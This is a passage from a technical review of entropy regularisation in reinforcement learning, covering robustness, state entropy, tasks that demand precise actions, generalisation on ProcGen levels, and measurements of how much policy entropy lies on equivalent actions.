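### Flat regions and smoother training

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the solutions. They built on Ahmed and colleagues, who had argued that randomness in the policy smooths the objective that training maximises. A random policy's score averages over nearby actions, so it can reflect a good action that a nearly deterministic policy would miss. Suppose only actions within 0.1 of zero earn a reward, and the policy is centred at 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3 draws in 100,000 earn the reward. With a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly 10% do, which gives training a usable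 signal.

Ahmed and colleagues first tested this in a five-by-five grid with a better reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Even with exact gradients, about 25% of random starting points led to the worse reward. With an entropy bonus that faded during training, none did. Since there was no sampling noise, the bonus helped by changing the optimisation surface, not by collecting better data.

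Ahmed and colleagues trained simulated robots using Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation. On Hopper and the two-legged Walker, policies with larger standard deviations ended with two to eight times the average reward of those with a standard deviation of 0.1. On HalfCheetah, all standard deviations led to similar rewards. The researchers measured these rewards with the randomness turned off, so the benefit on Hopper and Walker came entirely from randomness during training.

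Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured two properties of the trained networks to connect smoothness with robustness. One was the product of the layers' weight norms. With a suitable norm, this product limits how far a change in the observation can move the policy's average action. If the two layers of a simple network have norms of 3 and 2, an observation error of 0.01 can move the average action by at most 0.06. The products followed the same pattern as robustness, in that they tended to fall as entropy increased on Lorenz, and fell and then rose again on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

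The other property was Fisher information, which measures how sharply the policy's probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. They used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, as an indirect measure of flatness. A solution is flat if small parameter changes barely affect performance. Less robust agents tended to have larger Fisher values. But for a Gaussian policy with one action dimension, average action μ and standard deviation σ, the trace for the parameters of μ in a given state is

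‖∇μ‖² / σ²,

where ∇μ is the gradient of the average action with respect to those parameters. Doubling σ divides the trace by four even if the network that computes μ stays exactly the same. A low value may therefore reflect leftover randomness instead of a flatter solution.

The same pattern appears in two systems, which makes the smoothness explanation plausible, but the evidence is a correlation over five entropy settings. A direct test would vary the flatness or the weight norms while keeping the entropy schedule fixed.

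Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical link between a return that stays flat under parameter changes and a policy that tolerates changes in its actions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result for Gaussian policies of fixed width. A small parameter change ε moves the average action by about Jε, where the matrix J contains the rates at which each parameter moves the action. If the return is flat for parameter changes up to size E, the policy tolerates action shifts of a size that is at most about ‖J‖E. With ‖J‖ = 2 and E = 0.05, that upper limit is 0.1.

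Lee and Yoon report that tolerance to action changes also helps when transitions or rewards change, and their simulations support this. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) has since applied flatness training to language models.

However, flatness is not a reason to prefer an even split. If a decision has only two actions and they tie, the return is the same however probability is divided between them, so always choosing one action is exactly as flat as choosing each half the time. An entropy bonus could therefore lead training to flat, robust solutions and still leave tied actions with very unequal probabilities.

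### Randomness over states instead of actions

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) argue that action entropy typically adds noise around one dominant path. They examine whether an earlier proposal, a bonus for the entropy of the states an agent visits, makes agents more robust.

Action entropy and state entropy can favour different behaviour. In a small example, two ten-cell corridors each lead to a goal, and every cell offers two actions that both move the agent to the next cell. An agent that always enters the left corridor but tosses a coin to choose its action at each cell collects 10 log 2, or 6.93 nats, of action entropy. Splitting evenly between the corridors adds only 0.69 nats. The coin tosses add no state entropy, because they don't change which cells the agent visits. Using both corridors equally raises the entropy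 over cells from log 10 to log 20, the maximum for 20 cells.

The exactly optimal policy under action entropy would also use both corridors equally often, because they are mirror images. Ashlag and colleagues' claim that one path dominates therefore applies to what training tends to produce, or to maps where the routes differ, and not to maximum-entropy solutions in general.

Their theory parallels the earlier results for action entropy. Let d be the share of time the agent spends in each of S states. For altered rewards within a budget ε, they show that

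worst-case return = expected return + α(H(d) − log S) − ε.

The adversary can now exploit where the agent spends its time over the whole task, whereas under action entropy it exploits the agent's choices within each state. Ashlag and colleagues also prove a lower bound for altered dynamics, which weakens when they add action entropy.

They also prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly equal the loss from altered dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics can't change the return, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy. Because the bonus doesn't depend on reward, it would then be zero in every other task too.

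An even split can also be harmful when bad outcomes matter. Suppose a safe action always returns 1.01, while a gamble returns 11 with probability 0.9 and −89 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1. An agent that maximises only reward always takes the safe action. At a temperature well above 0.01, an agent with an entropy bonus splits almost evenly between the two, so about 5% of its episodes return −89. Ashlag and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the damage to the worst outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

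The experiments used an eight-by-eight grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. Agents trained on the empty grid with A2C, a close relative of A3C, using the largest entropy coefficients that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. Each method had 25 training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall across part of the grid | State entropy clearly best |
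| Seven small blocks at random positions | Both kinds of entropy help, action entropy slightly more |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Action entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

In the puck-pushing task, trained with PPO, state entropy again did much better than action entropy when blocks closed the usual route.

This appears to conflict with the success of action entropy in Eysenbach and Levine's version of the task, but they used soft actor-critic, which counts entropy as reward, while PPO and A2C usually add it to the loss. The two studies also put the blocks in different places and used different rules for choosing coefficients. Whether action entropy helps can therefore depend on the set-up.

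The agents with state entropy also received an action-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a finished agent and trained it for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its action entropy dropped sharply but its robustness hardly changed, so robustness evidently didn't require high action entropy throughout an episode. A random choice at a fork could still be important, because one fair coin toss in a 100-step episode adds only 0.007 nats per step on average. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the use of several routes separately from general action noise, but it doesn't test whether the routes need equal probability. Agents that visit more states also gain more experience during training.

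State entropy is also hard to estimate from few attempts. If the estimate uses a single episode, the agent can score well by taking the same long, winding path every time, which gives no protection when that path is blocked. When Ashlag and colleagues used only four attempts per estimate, state entropy's advantage over action entropy was no longer clear. Performance without disturbances barely changed, so a developer who tested only normal conditions could easily miss the problem. Estimation also gets harder as the number of state features grows. With six features, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many attempts, compared with four times for an ordinary average. In the puck task, they limited this difficulty by measuring the entropy of only the puck's two coordinates.

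### Tasks that demand precise actions

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) begins with a small task in which entropy draws the agent away from the only good outcome. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and receives a reward of 1 if its number is within 0.1 of zero, but −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature is 1.

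An agent that cares only about reward should go to the good state and then choose precisely. The soft values of the first choice are

- good state: 0.99 × log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.603
- bad state: 0.99 × log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.304.

The bad state scores higher because the agent can act completely at random there without losing any more reward. The exact softmax policy therefore goes to the bad state 57% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' run, soft actor-critic's Gaussian policy placed its single peak on the wrong side, and almost every attempt ended in the bad state. PPO without an entropy bonus learned the right choice.

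The failure depends on temperature. In this task, the preference reverses at α = 2/log 10, or about 0.87. At α = 0.2, the exact softmax policy favours the good state by about 2,000 to 1. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that a task with a similar failure can be built for any positive temperature. They insert extra states into an existing task and tune how many actions lead back to the original path. The policy that maximises reward stays the same, but the maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state can become anything. The proof does not show how common such failures are.

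They looked for the same effect in three control tasks: steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a path and walking with a four-legged robot. Over five runs, PPO without an entropy bonus beat soft actor-critic with α = 0.2 on all three. Soft actor-critic could fly the quadrotor under simplified controls but failed when it had to set the speed of each rotor separately.

PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two value estimates from the same soft actor-critic data, one counting reward and future entropy and the other counting only reward. At one moment, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the estimate with entropy favoured an action that took it further off the path. The reward-only estimate favoured a small set of actions that steered it back, as PPO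 did.

They then modified soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning to use the reward-only estimate wherever the two estimates disagreed strongly, and called this modification AdaEnt. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
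| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic with AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt keeps the entropy term in the current decision and removes future entropy from the value estimate only in the states where it switches. The improvement therefore suggests that the problem comes from giving credit for later randomness. Yu and colleagues had also found this credit unnecessary in soft actor-critic. The vehicle results overlap considerably, but the quadrotor result is clearer.

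The test for disagreement is crude because it compares the two sets of values by the angle between them, which can be tiny even when they rank the actions in opposite orders. For two actions with values (−100, −101) and (−101, −100), the similarity score is 0.99995 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues present AdaEnt as a check on their explanation, not as a practical algorithm.

These failures provide little evidence about how to divide probability between tied actions, because the critical states have only a narrow range of good actions. But they show that a preference for open-ended states can harm the agent as well as protect it. Keeping away from a cliff is useful when a safer route reaches the same goal, but the same preference steers the agent away from success when the only route runs through a state that demands precision.

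Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on three other tasks. In one of them, the agent starts in front of a wall and can reach the goal equally well round either end. PPO never found a way round, because its policy stayed aimed at the wall while its randomness shrank. Soft actor-critic averaged a return of about 502, which includes a reward of 500 for reaching the goal. Entropy helped the agent find a route, but actions drawn from a single bell curve wide enough to cover both ends would often have sent it into the wall, so the trained policy must have settled on one end.

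## Experiments on levels never seen in training

A stronger entropy bonus tends to raise scores on levels the agent never saw in training. But the bonus acts only in states the agent visits, so the agent's behaviour on a new level depends on how its neural network extrapolates. The largest gains on mazes came from agents that explored where they were unsure of the right action, which is different from dividing probability evenly between equally good actions.

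### What training leaves open

Researchers usually test generalisation with a level generator, a program that turns each random seed into a new layout of the same game. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays held-out levels from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the agent's return on the training levels minus its return on the held-out levels. The standard benchmark, ProcGen, has 16 such games, in which the agent sees a small colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

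Two policies can have identical action probabilities in every state they can reach on the training levels but behave differently on a held-out level. For example, one might split evenly between two good routes while the other walks into a wall 99% of the time. On the training levels, they visit the same states equally often and earn the same reward and entropy bonus, whether the bonus is in the loss or in the reward. The earlier uniqueness proofs don't rule out this difference, because they cover only the states of the training problem and a new level adds others.

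A network shares its parameters across states, so a bonus that makes the policy more random on training levels will probably also make it more random on similar new ones. But training does not control where that extra randomness occurs.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a ProcGen game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The agents had trained on 100,000 levels, so the cause was not a shortage of layouts. The failure also occurred with an entropy bonus in place, since the agents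 were trained using PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.01.

There is no reason to expect the entropy bonus to prevent this failure. In every training state, the same actions serve both "reach the coin" and "go right", so a policy that fits either description earns the same reward and entropy bonus. The bonus evens out the choice between equally good actions, such as jumping over an obstacle a moment earlier or later, but it does not divide the agent's behaviour evenly between two goals that fit the training levels equally well.

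Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that weighted colour and shape equally would go to each about half the time. The agent instead went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way to it.

Changing the training levels worked much better. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure on CoinRun. In those levels an agent that runs past the coin misses the reward, so the two goals no longer lead to the same score.

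The entropy term could still help indirectly. A more random agent sees more states during training, and it may rely less on accidental features of the training levels. If it still acts randomly on a held-out level, it can also try something different after a failure.

### Seeing more states

Wider coverage helps most directly when a held-out level begins in a state that the agent could have reached in training, because the agent then only needs to have learned what to do there. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls such levels reachable. It treats all held-out ProcGen levels as unreachable because the range of possible levels is large and varied.

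Coverage may also help on unreachable levels, and Weltevrede and colleagues explain why with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is in the centre. The four training tasks each start at the end of a different arm and have different background colours. Along the shortest paths, colour perfectly predicts the best move, so a network can learn "on blue, go down" and fail when the background is a new colour. Extra moves connect the ends of neighbouring arms. If the agent uses them to visit every arm in every colour, only position still predicts the best move.

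Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, and PPO then learns only from the steps after them. They tested Explore-Go on the cross with up to eight random starting moves and compared it with ordinary PPO across 100 runs. PPO mastered the training tasks but did not consistently solve tasks with a new background colour. Explore-Go learned more slowly but reached a similar training score and did significantly better on the new colours.

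This benefit does not depend on ties. Every position on an arm has a single best move, so an agent that randomised only between tied actions would never leave the shortest path. An entropy bonus causes some detours, but they become rare as the policy puts more probability on the best move. An agent with a 1% chance of leaving the shortest path on each move does so in only about 4% of four-move episodes.

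In the ProcGen experiments, a separate agent explored for up to 200 steps per episode using random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar observations. Over five runs per game, Weltevrede and colleagues saw no clear difference from PPO in 11 games. Held-out scores were perhaps better than PPO's in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and perhaps worse in Chaser and Ninja.

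In the three games where performance seemed to improve, other objects move on their own, so the state changes even if the explorer hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore suspect that their explorer was not reaching many new places. The main agent also had less data than PPO for the same number of game steps, because it did not learn from the exploratory steps. For both reasons, the experiment is a weak test of whether coverage helps.

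A later paper on the same method, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), argues that exploration helps on unreachable levels only indirectly, as training on altered copies of an image helps an image classifier. It conjectures that the extra states help most when the value targets, the estimates of return that the network learns to match, are accurate. A large entropy bonus leads the agent to more states but could make these targets less accurate, because the returns it collects there are lowered by its own random mistakes.

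### Relying less on accidents

An entropy bonus also limits how confident a policy becomes. Suppose a patch of background on the training levels happens to mark places where jumping is worth 0.1 more than walking. At a temperature of 0.05, the log-odds of jumping settle at 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the agent jumps 88% of the time. Without the bonus, training keeps pushing that probability towards 1. If the same patch appears on a held-out level where walking is right, and the network responds to it the same way, the regularised agent still walks 12% of the time. At a temperature of 0.01 it walks only about once in 22,000 times, so the bonus gives almost no protection when it is small compared with the difference in value.

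Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of entropy regularisation by varying only PPO's entropy coefficient. They trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 512 million steps, with three runs per setting. Raising the coefficient improved generalisation more than dropout, weight penalties, image alterations or batch normalisation did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because agents using some of the other methods trained for only half as many steps.

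In the same study, Cobbe and colleagues left the entropy bonus unchanged and instead replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate during training. They found a similar improvement. Random replacements ignore action values, so they add as much probability to a fatal jump as to a safe one. If they help as much as the entropy bonus, the benefit on CoinRun probably came from randomness in general, and choosing evenly between good actions was not necessary.

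Cobbe and colleagues expected smaller gains in games that are already random, and they had little success combining either kind of randomness with other forms of regularisation. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) reports that almost all earlier regularisation techniques lowered performance relative to the baseline in its CoinRun tests. It conjectures that techniques relying on randomness can make training less stable.

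### Entropy in the reward on sixteen games

Choe and Kim provide broader evidence by testing Entropy Advantage Policy Optimisation (EAPO), the method they developed to control wandering in the empty grid room, on the ProcGen games. They set the discount factor for future entropy to 0.8, so entropy ten steps ahead has about a tenth of the weight of immediate entropy. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 held-out levels, with ten runs per setting. The table gives average held-out scores with 95% confidence intervals, rescaled so that 0 is trivial performance and 1 is roughly the best possible.

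| Method | Weight on entropy | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, entropy in the loss | 0.001 | 0.38 ± 0.11 |
| PPO, entropy in the loss | 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |
| EAPO, entropy in the reward | 0.005 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| EAPO, entropy in the reward | 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Soft actor-critic for discrete actions | 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.10 |

EAPO also scored higher than PPO on the training levels, so part of its advantage on unseen levels comes from better learning rather than better generalisation. Choe and Kim chose EAPO's settings using BigFish, Climber and Dodgeball, and two of these are among the games with the largest gains. Plunder was not used for tuning, however, and its score rose from 4.16 to 9.00.

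Adding entropy to the reward was not enough by itself. Discrete soft actor-critic also does this, but it scored far below PPO, even though Choe and Kim reported its best average during training instead of its final one. It did reasonably well only in games where surviving longer brings more reward, which fits the tendency of an entropy reward to lengthen episodes.

Comparing the two weights within each method isolates the effect of the weight. The larger weight gave a higher average held-out score in 13 of the 16 games for PPO and in 12 for EAPO. Most of these differences are small, and the confidence intervals for the overall scores overlap heavily. In BossFight the effect reversed for EAPO, which scored 9.58 with the smaller weight and 7.49 with the larger. Choe and Kim note that the larger weight gave similar or worse scores in training but better ones on held-out levels, so faster learning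 cannot explain this improvement.

An agent can narrow its generalisation gap without raising its held-out score, just by doing worse on the training levels. In Chaser, the larger weight narrowed EAPO's gap but lowered its held-out score from 11.12 to 10.50. For this reason, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) recommends comparing held-out return with that of a uniformly random policy. It also warns that the result depends on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.

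Choe and Kim measured the agents' total action entropy over an episode in four of the games. Total entropy is a poor measure of how evenly a policy chooses among equally good actions, so its link with better scores provides little evidence about the effect of choosing evenly.

### Two doors and five tries

The clearest argument for an even split on unfamiliar levels is that it hedges at test time. Random choice lets the agent recover from a wrong first guess, as with repeated tries at the closed route in the grid. Suppose a held-out level has two doors, only one of which opens, and the agent can neither tell which one nor remember its failures. Within five tries, a fixed choice succeeds in half of such levels and an even random choice in about 97%.

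The split need not be even to help. The table assumes that the agent's favoured door is the right one half the time.

| Probability of the favoured door | Success on the first try | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% |

An agent with memory needs no randomness, because it can try the other door after a failure and so always succeeds by the second attempt.

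The entropy term responds to action values on levels the agent has already learned, so it does not target ties that arise only from the agent's limited evidence. On the training levels, the agent has learned which door opens, so the two doors have different action values and the policy favours the right one. On a held-out level, the doors are equally promising given the agent's evidence, but the network may still favour one just as strongly and be wrong half the time.

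Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turn this into a general theory. Even when the screen shows everything that matters, a limited set of training levels is consistent with several rules for reading it. Each held-out episode is then like a game in which one of those rules has been drawn at random and hidden from the agent. They call this game the epistemic POMDP (a POMDP is a decision problem with hidden information). They prove that a policy's expected held-out return equals its return in this game if the assumed probabilities of the rules are right. The best policy for such a game generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory generally chooses actions with some randomness.

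Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the two doors. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must choose the correct label from ten. Each wrong guess earns a reward of −1, and the same picture stays until the agent is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained a deep Q-network, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first failure, and with one that tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the deep Q-network did worst on new ones.

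The best random policy without memory follows from a short calculation. Let p_y be the probability that label y is correct and π_y the probability of guessing it. If y is correct, the agent makes 1/π_y − 1 wrong guesses on average, so the expected cost is

Σ p_y (1/π_y − 1).

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another must leave the average number of wrong guesses unchanged. This requires p_y/π_y² to be the same for every label, so π_y is proportional to the square root of p_y. The next table shows the average number of wrong guesses when only two labels are plausible.

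| Rule | Labels equally likely | One label 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely label, 20 guesses at most | 10 | 4 |
| Even random choice | 1 | 1 |
| Square-root rule | 1 | 0.8 |
| Work down the list, using memory | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An even split is the best memoryless rule only when both labels are equally likely. If their probabilities are 80% and 20%, an agent following the square-root rule guesses the more likely label two-thirds of the time.

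A softmax policy can match the square-root rule. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for a single state at temperature 1, the maximum-entropy policy for rewards r_k is the best memoryless policy if the probability that action k is right is proportional to exp(2r_k). For example, a policy that chooses one action twice as often as another would suit an agent for which that action is four times as likely to be right. But the temperature and the rewards are not set according to the agent's uncertainty, so in practice a match would be a coincidence.

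### Randomness in the wrong place

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness everywhere can bring almost no benefit. For example, an agent might descend a tree by making ten successive choices between left and right. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and reaching any other place on that row sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first choice and then keeps going the same way, so half its attempts succeed. If the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, only 19% of its attempts succeed. With twenty choices instead of ten, only 7% succeed.

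The policy needs to split evenly only at the first choice. The proof covers policies whose entropy stays above some fixed level in every state. A softmax policy becomes less random where mistakes lose a lot of reward, so it fails this badly only if the temperature is high enough to keep it random at the later choices too.

When an agent cannot tell which version of a level it is in, its best choice may be an action that is not optimal in any version. Suppose a level has two equally likely versions. One risky action gives a reward of 1 in the first version and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe action always gives 0. Either risky action averages −0.5, so an agent that cannot tell the versions apart should choose the safe one. On training levels where it can tell them apart, one of the risky actions is always best, so an even split among the best actions would never include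 the safe action.

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP, a method that makes the policy more random only where the evidence is unclear. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these values to add up to 1. For example, two policies with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) combine into an even split, while two that both have (0.9, 0.1) stay at (0.9, 0.1). A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combination.

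In tests on four ProcGen games with five runs each, LEEP scored higher on held-out levels than PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With 50 training mazes instead of 200, PPO's held-out return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. PPO's entropy bonus had evidently not preserved enough randomness, or had not preserved it in the states that needed it.

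### Policies trained to explore

An agent that acts randomly searches a maze inefficiently because it keeps changing direction. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, therefore trained a separate policy to explore. It maximises the entropy of the states it visits within an episode, not the entropy of its actions. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and the second most similar earlier image from the same episode. The policy has memory, so it can explore without randomness. For example, a policy that always follows the right-hand wall can cover a whole maze with only one possible action in each state.

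Exploration carried over to held-out levels much better than reward-seeking did. Zisselman and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on 200 levels, with four runs each. The table gives the relative gap, which is the difference between training and held-out scores as a percentage of the training score.

| Game | Exploration policy | Reward-trained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
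| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploration policy had the smaller gap in every ProcGen game except Ninja. The exact figures are uncertain, since its gap in Maze was 7.7% in a separate set of three runs with the same choice of similar image. The two columns also use different rewards. PPO is scored on its reward from the game, and the exploration policy on its own exploration reward. In Maze, the exploration policy avoids the goal because reaching it ends the episode, so it is no use as a maze solver by itself. Relative gaps also depend on where a scale starts. A fall from 10 to 8 is 20%, but adding 100 to both scores makes it less than 2%.

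To solve the games, Zisselman and colleagues combined the exploration policy with ten reward-trained agents in a method called ExpGen. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of them agree. Over ten runs, ExpGen raised PPO's held-out score from 5.6 to 8.3 in Maze, from 2.4 to 7.4 in Heist and from 5.8 to 6.7 in Jumper. It did worse than PPO in Plunder and Leaper. For each game, the researchers chose how many agents had to agree. In five games they required only one, which in effect turned exploration off.

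They also ran LEEP on all 16 games. On held-out levels, it scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower in the other 13. These scores are another example of how the gap can mislead.

| Game and method | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Maze, ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Miner, PPO | 11.3 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Miner, LEEP | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

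In Maze, ExpGen has a much smaller gap between training and test performance than PPO because it solves more new mazes. LEEP also has a much smaller gap than PPO in Miner, but this is because it hardly learned the game.

An agent with memory can hedge, but training it for reward does not necessarily teach it to do so. Adding a memory unit to PPO left its held-out score in Maze at 5.4, about the same as without one. In another test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, so that an agent with memory could learn about a maze only by moving around in it. The agent solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than an untrained policy on new ones. It had used its memory to identify which training maze it was in rather than to search an unfamiliar one.

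To separate the effect of exploration from that of random choice in Maze, Zisselman and colleagues kept the ten voting agents but replaced the exploration policy with random actions whenever the agents disagreed. This version scored 6.2 on held-out levels, compared with 5.6 for PPO and 8.2 for ExpGen. Choosing at random when unsure therefore accounted for at most 0.6 of ExpGen's 2.6-point improvement over PPO, and most of the rest came from searching the maze systematically.

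## Measurements of trained policies: how much randomness lies on equivalent actions

In a study of eight video games, between 32% and 66% of the entropy of trained policies came from actions that had exactly the same effect as another available action. High entropy is therefore weak evidence that a policy chooses among actions with different effects. When the remaining randomness was removed, some agents did worse than chance on unseen levels, while others improved.

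Abhisek Keshari reported these measurements in September 2026 in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*. The agents used PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 in the loss. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues used the same coefficient when they introduced the ProcGen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Each agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the 25 million that Cobbe and colleagues recommend at this difficulty. Three runs with each of two network designs gave six saved policies, or checkpoints, per game and 48 in total. Each checkpoint played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on levels from a held-out set of 100. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random also played the same levels, and Keshari calls this random policy's score the floor.

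### Fifteen labels, four to eleven effects

Every ProcGen game offers the same 15 actions so that one training program can run them all, but most of the games need fewer. To find actions that do the same thing, Keshari collected 400 states per game by random play and made exact copies of each. From every copy, a program took one of the 15 actions, did nothing for four more steps, and recorded the images, the rewards and whether the episode ended. The games are deterministic, so two actions with identical records have the same effect over those five steps, though the test would miss effects that appear later.

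The number of distinct effects ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. In FruitBot and Miner, for example, three leftward moves all have one effect, and three rightward moves all have another.

Raw entropy treats all 15 labels as different. Merged entropy first adds up the probabilities of labels with the same effect, then takes the entropy of the totals. Baram and colleagues had shown that, in deterministic environments, this gives the entropy of the next state. The two quantities are linked by

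raw entropy = merged entropy + average entropy within each group of duplicates,

where the average weights each group by its total probability. The last term, divided by raw entropy, is the share that lies on equivalent actions.

Suppose an agent can only go left or right, and each direction has three labels.

| Probability of left, right | Split within each direction | Raw entropy | Merged entropy | Share on duplicates |
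|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | even | 1.792 | 0.693 | 61% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | even | 1.424 | 0.325 | 77% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.325 | 66% |

The agent in the second row is 90% committed to going left, yet its raw entropy is 79% of the maximum.

### The measured shares

The next table gives averages over the states that the agents visited when they sampled their actions. The largest possible raw entropy is log 15, or 2.708 nats.

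| Game | Distinct effects | Raw entropy | Merged entropy | Share on duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 11 | 1.794 | 1.124 | 37% |
| FruitBot | 4 | 2.077 | 0.697 | 66% |
| BigFish | 9 | 1.974 | 1.321 | 33% |
| CoinRun | 9 | 2.261 | 0.928 | 59% |
| Miner | 5 | 2.083 | 0.716 | 66% |
| Dodgeball | 10 | 2.426 | 1.655 | 32% |
| BossFight | 10 | 2.328 | 1.366 | 41% |
| Heist | 9 | 2.569 | 1.689 | 34% |

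These figures come from testing for duplicates separately in each state. Merging only the labels that matched in every sampled state of a game lowers the shares to between 26% and 62%. CoinRun's share falls the most, from 59% to 33%, because many of its actions are duplicates in some states but not in others.

Raw entropy can therefore be a misleading measure of whether training has settled on a policy. With a cut-off of 2.0 nats, six of the eight games count as unsettled. Merging equivalent actions in each state and scaling the cut-off to the number of distinct effects leaves only CoinRun and Heist. FruitBot's raw entropy was higher in agents trained for 25 million steps (2.220 nats) than in those trained for 8 million, but its merged entropy hardly differed (0.722). Both sets of agents scored far above the floor.

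Duplicates are the clearest example of tied actions, since two labels with the same effect have the same action value whatever the agent does next. The theory for a single decision predicts that an entropy bonus will spread probability evenly over them. Large shares are consistent with that prediction but don't require an even split. In the left-or-right example, the policy in the third row favours one label over its duplicates by eight to one, yet its share is higher than that of the perfectly even policy in the first row. Testing for evenness would require comparing the entropy within each group with the logarithm of the number of labels in it, but Keshari reports only the combined shares.

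The shares also don't show that the entropy term had any effect, because a policy that has learned nothing also has much of its entropy on duplicates. In Miner, three labels mean left, three mean right, and the other nine are divided among three effects. Depending on how those nine are divided, a uniformly random policy would have between 41% and 50% of its entropy on duplicates. The trained agents have 47% when the grouping is fixed for the whole game. In FruitBot, a random policy would have 50% to 57%, and the trained agents have 62%. Most of the share may reflect how many labels the designers gave each effect.

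An even split could also be left over from the start of training. Networks usually begin with nearly equal action probabilities, and exact policy-gradient updates keep two duplicate actions equally likely if they start that way, even without an entropy term. Every agent in the study had an entropy coefficient of 0.01, so there are no agents without the bonus for comparison. Training the same agents at several coefficients, including zero, and measuring the split among equivalent actions would show whether the bonus causes it.

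Merged entropy measures how spread out a policy's effects are, not which effects it favours, so it also can't show whether extra labels bias the policy towards certain effects. In Baram and colleagues' four-room grid, such a bias kept soft actor-critic near its starting corner.

### Taking the randomness away at test time

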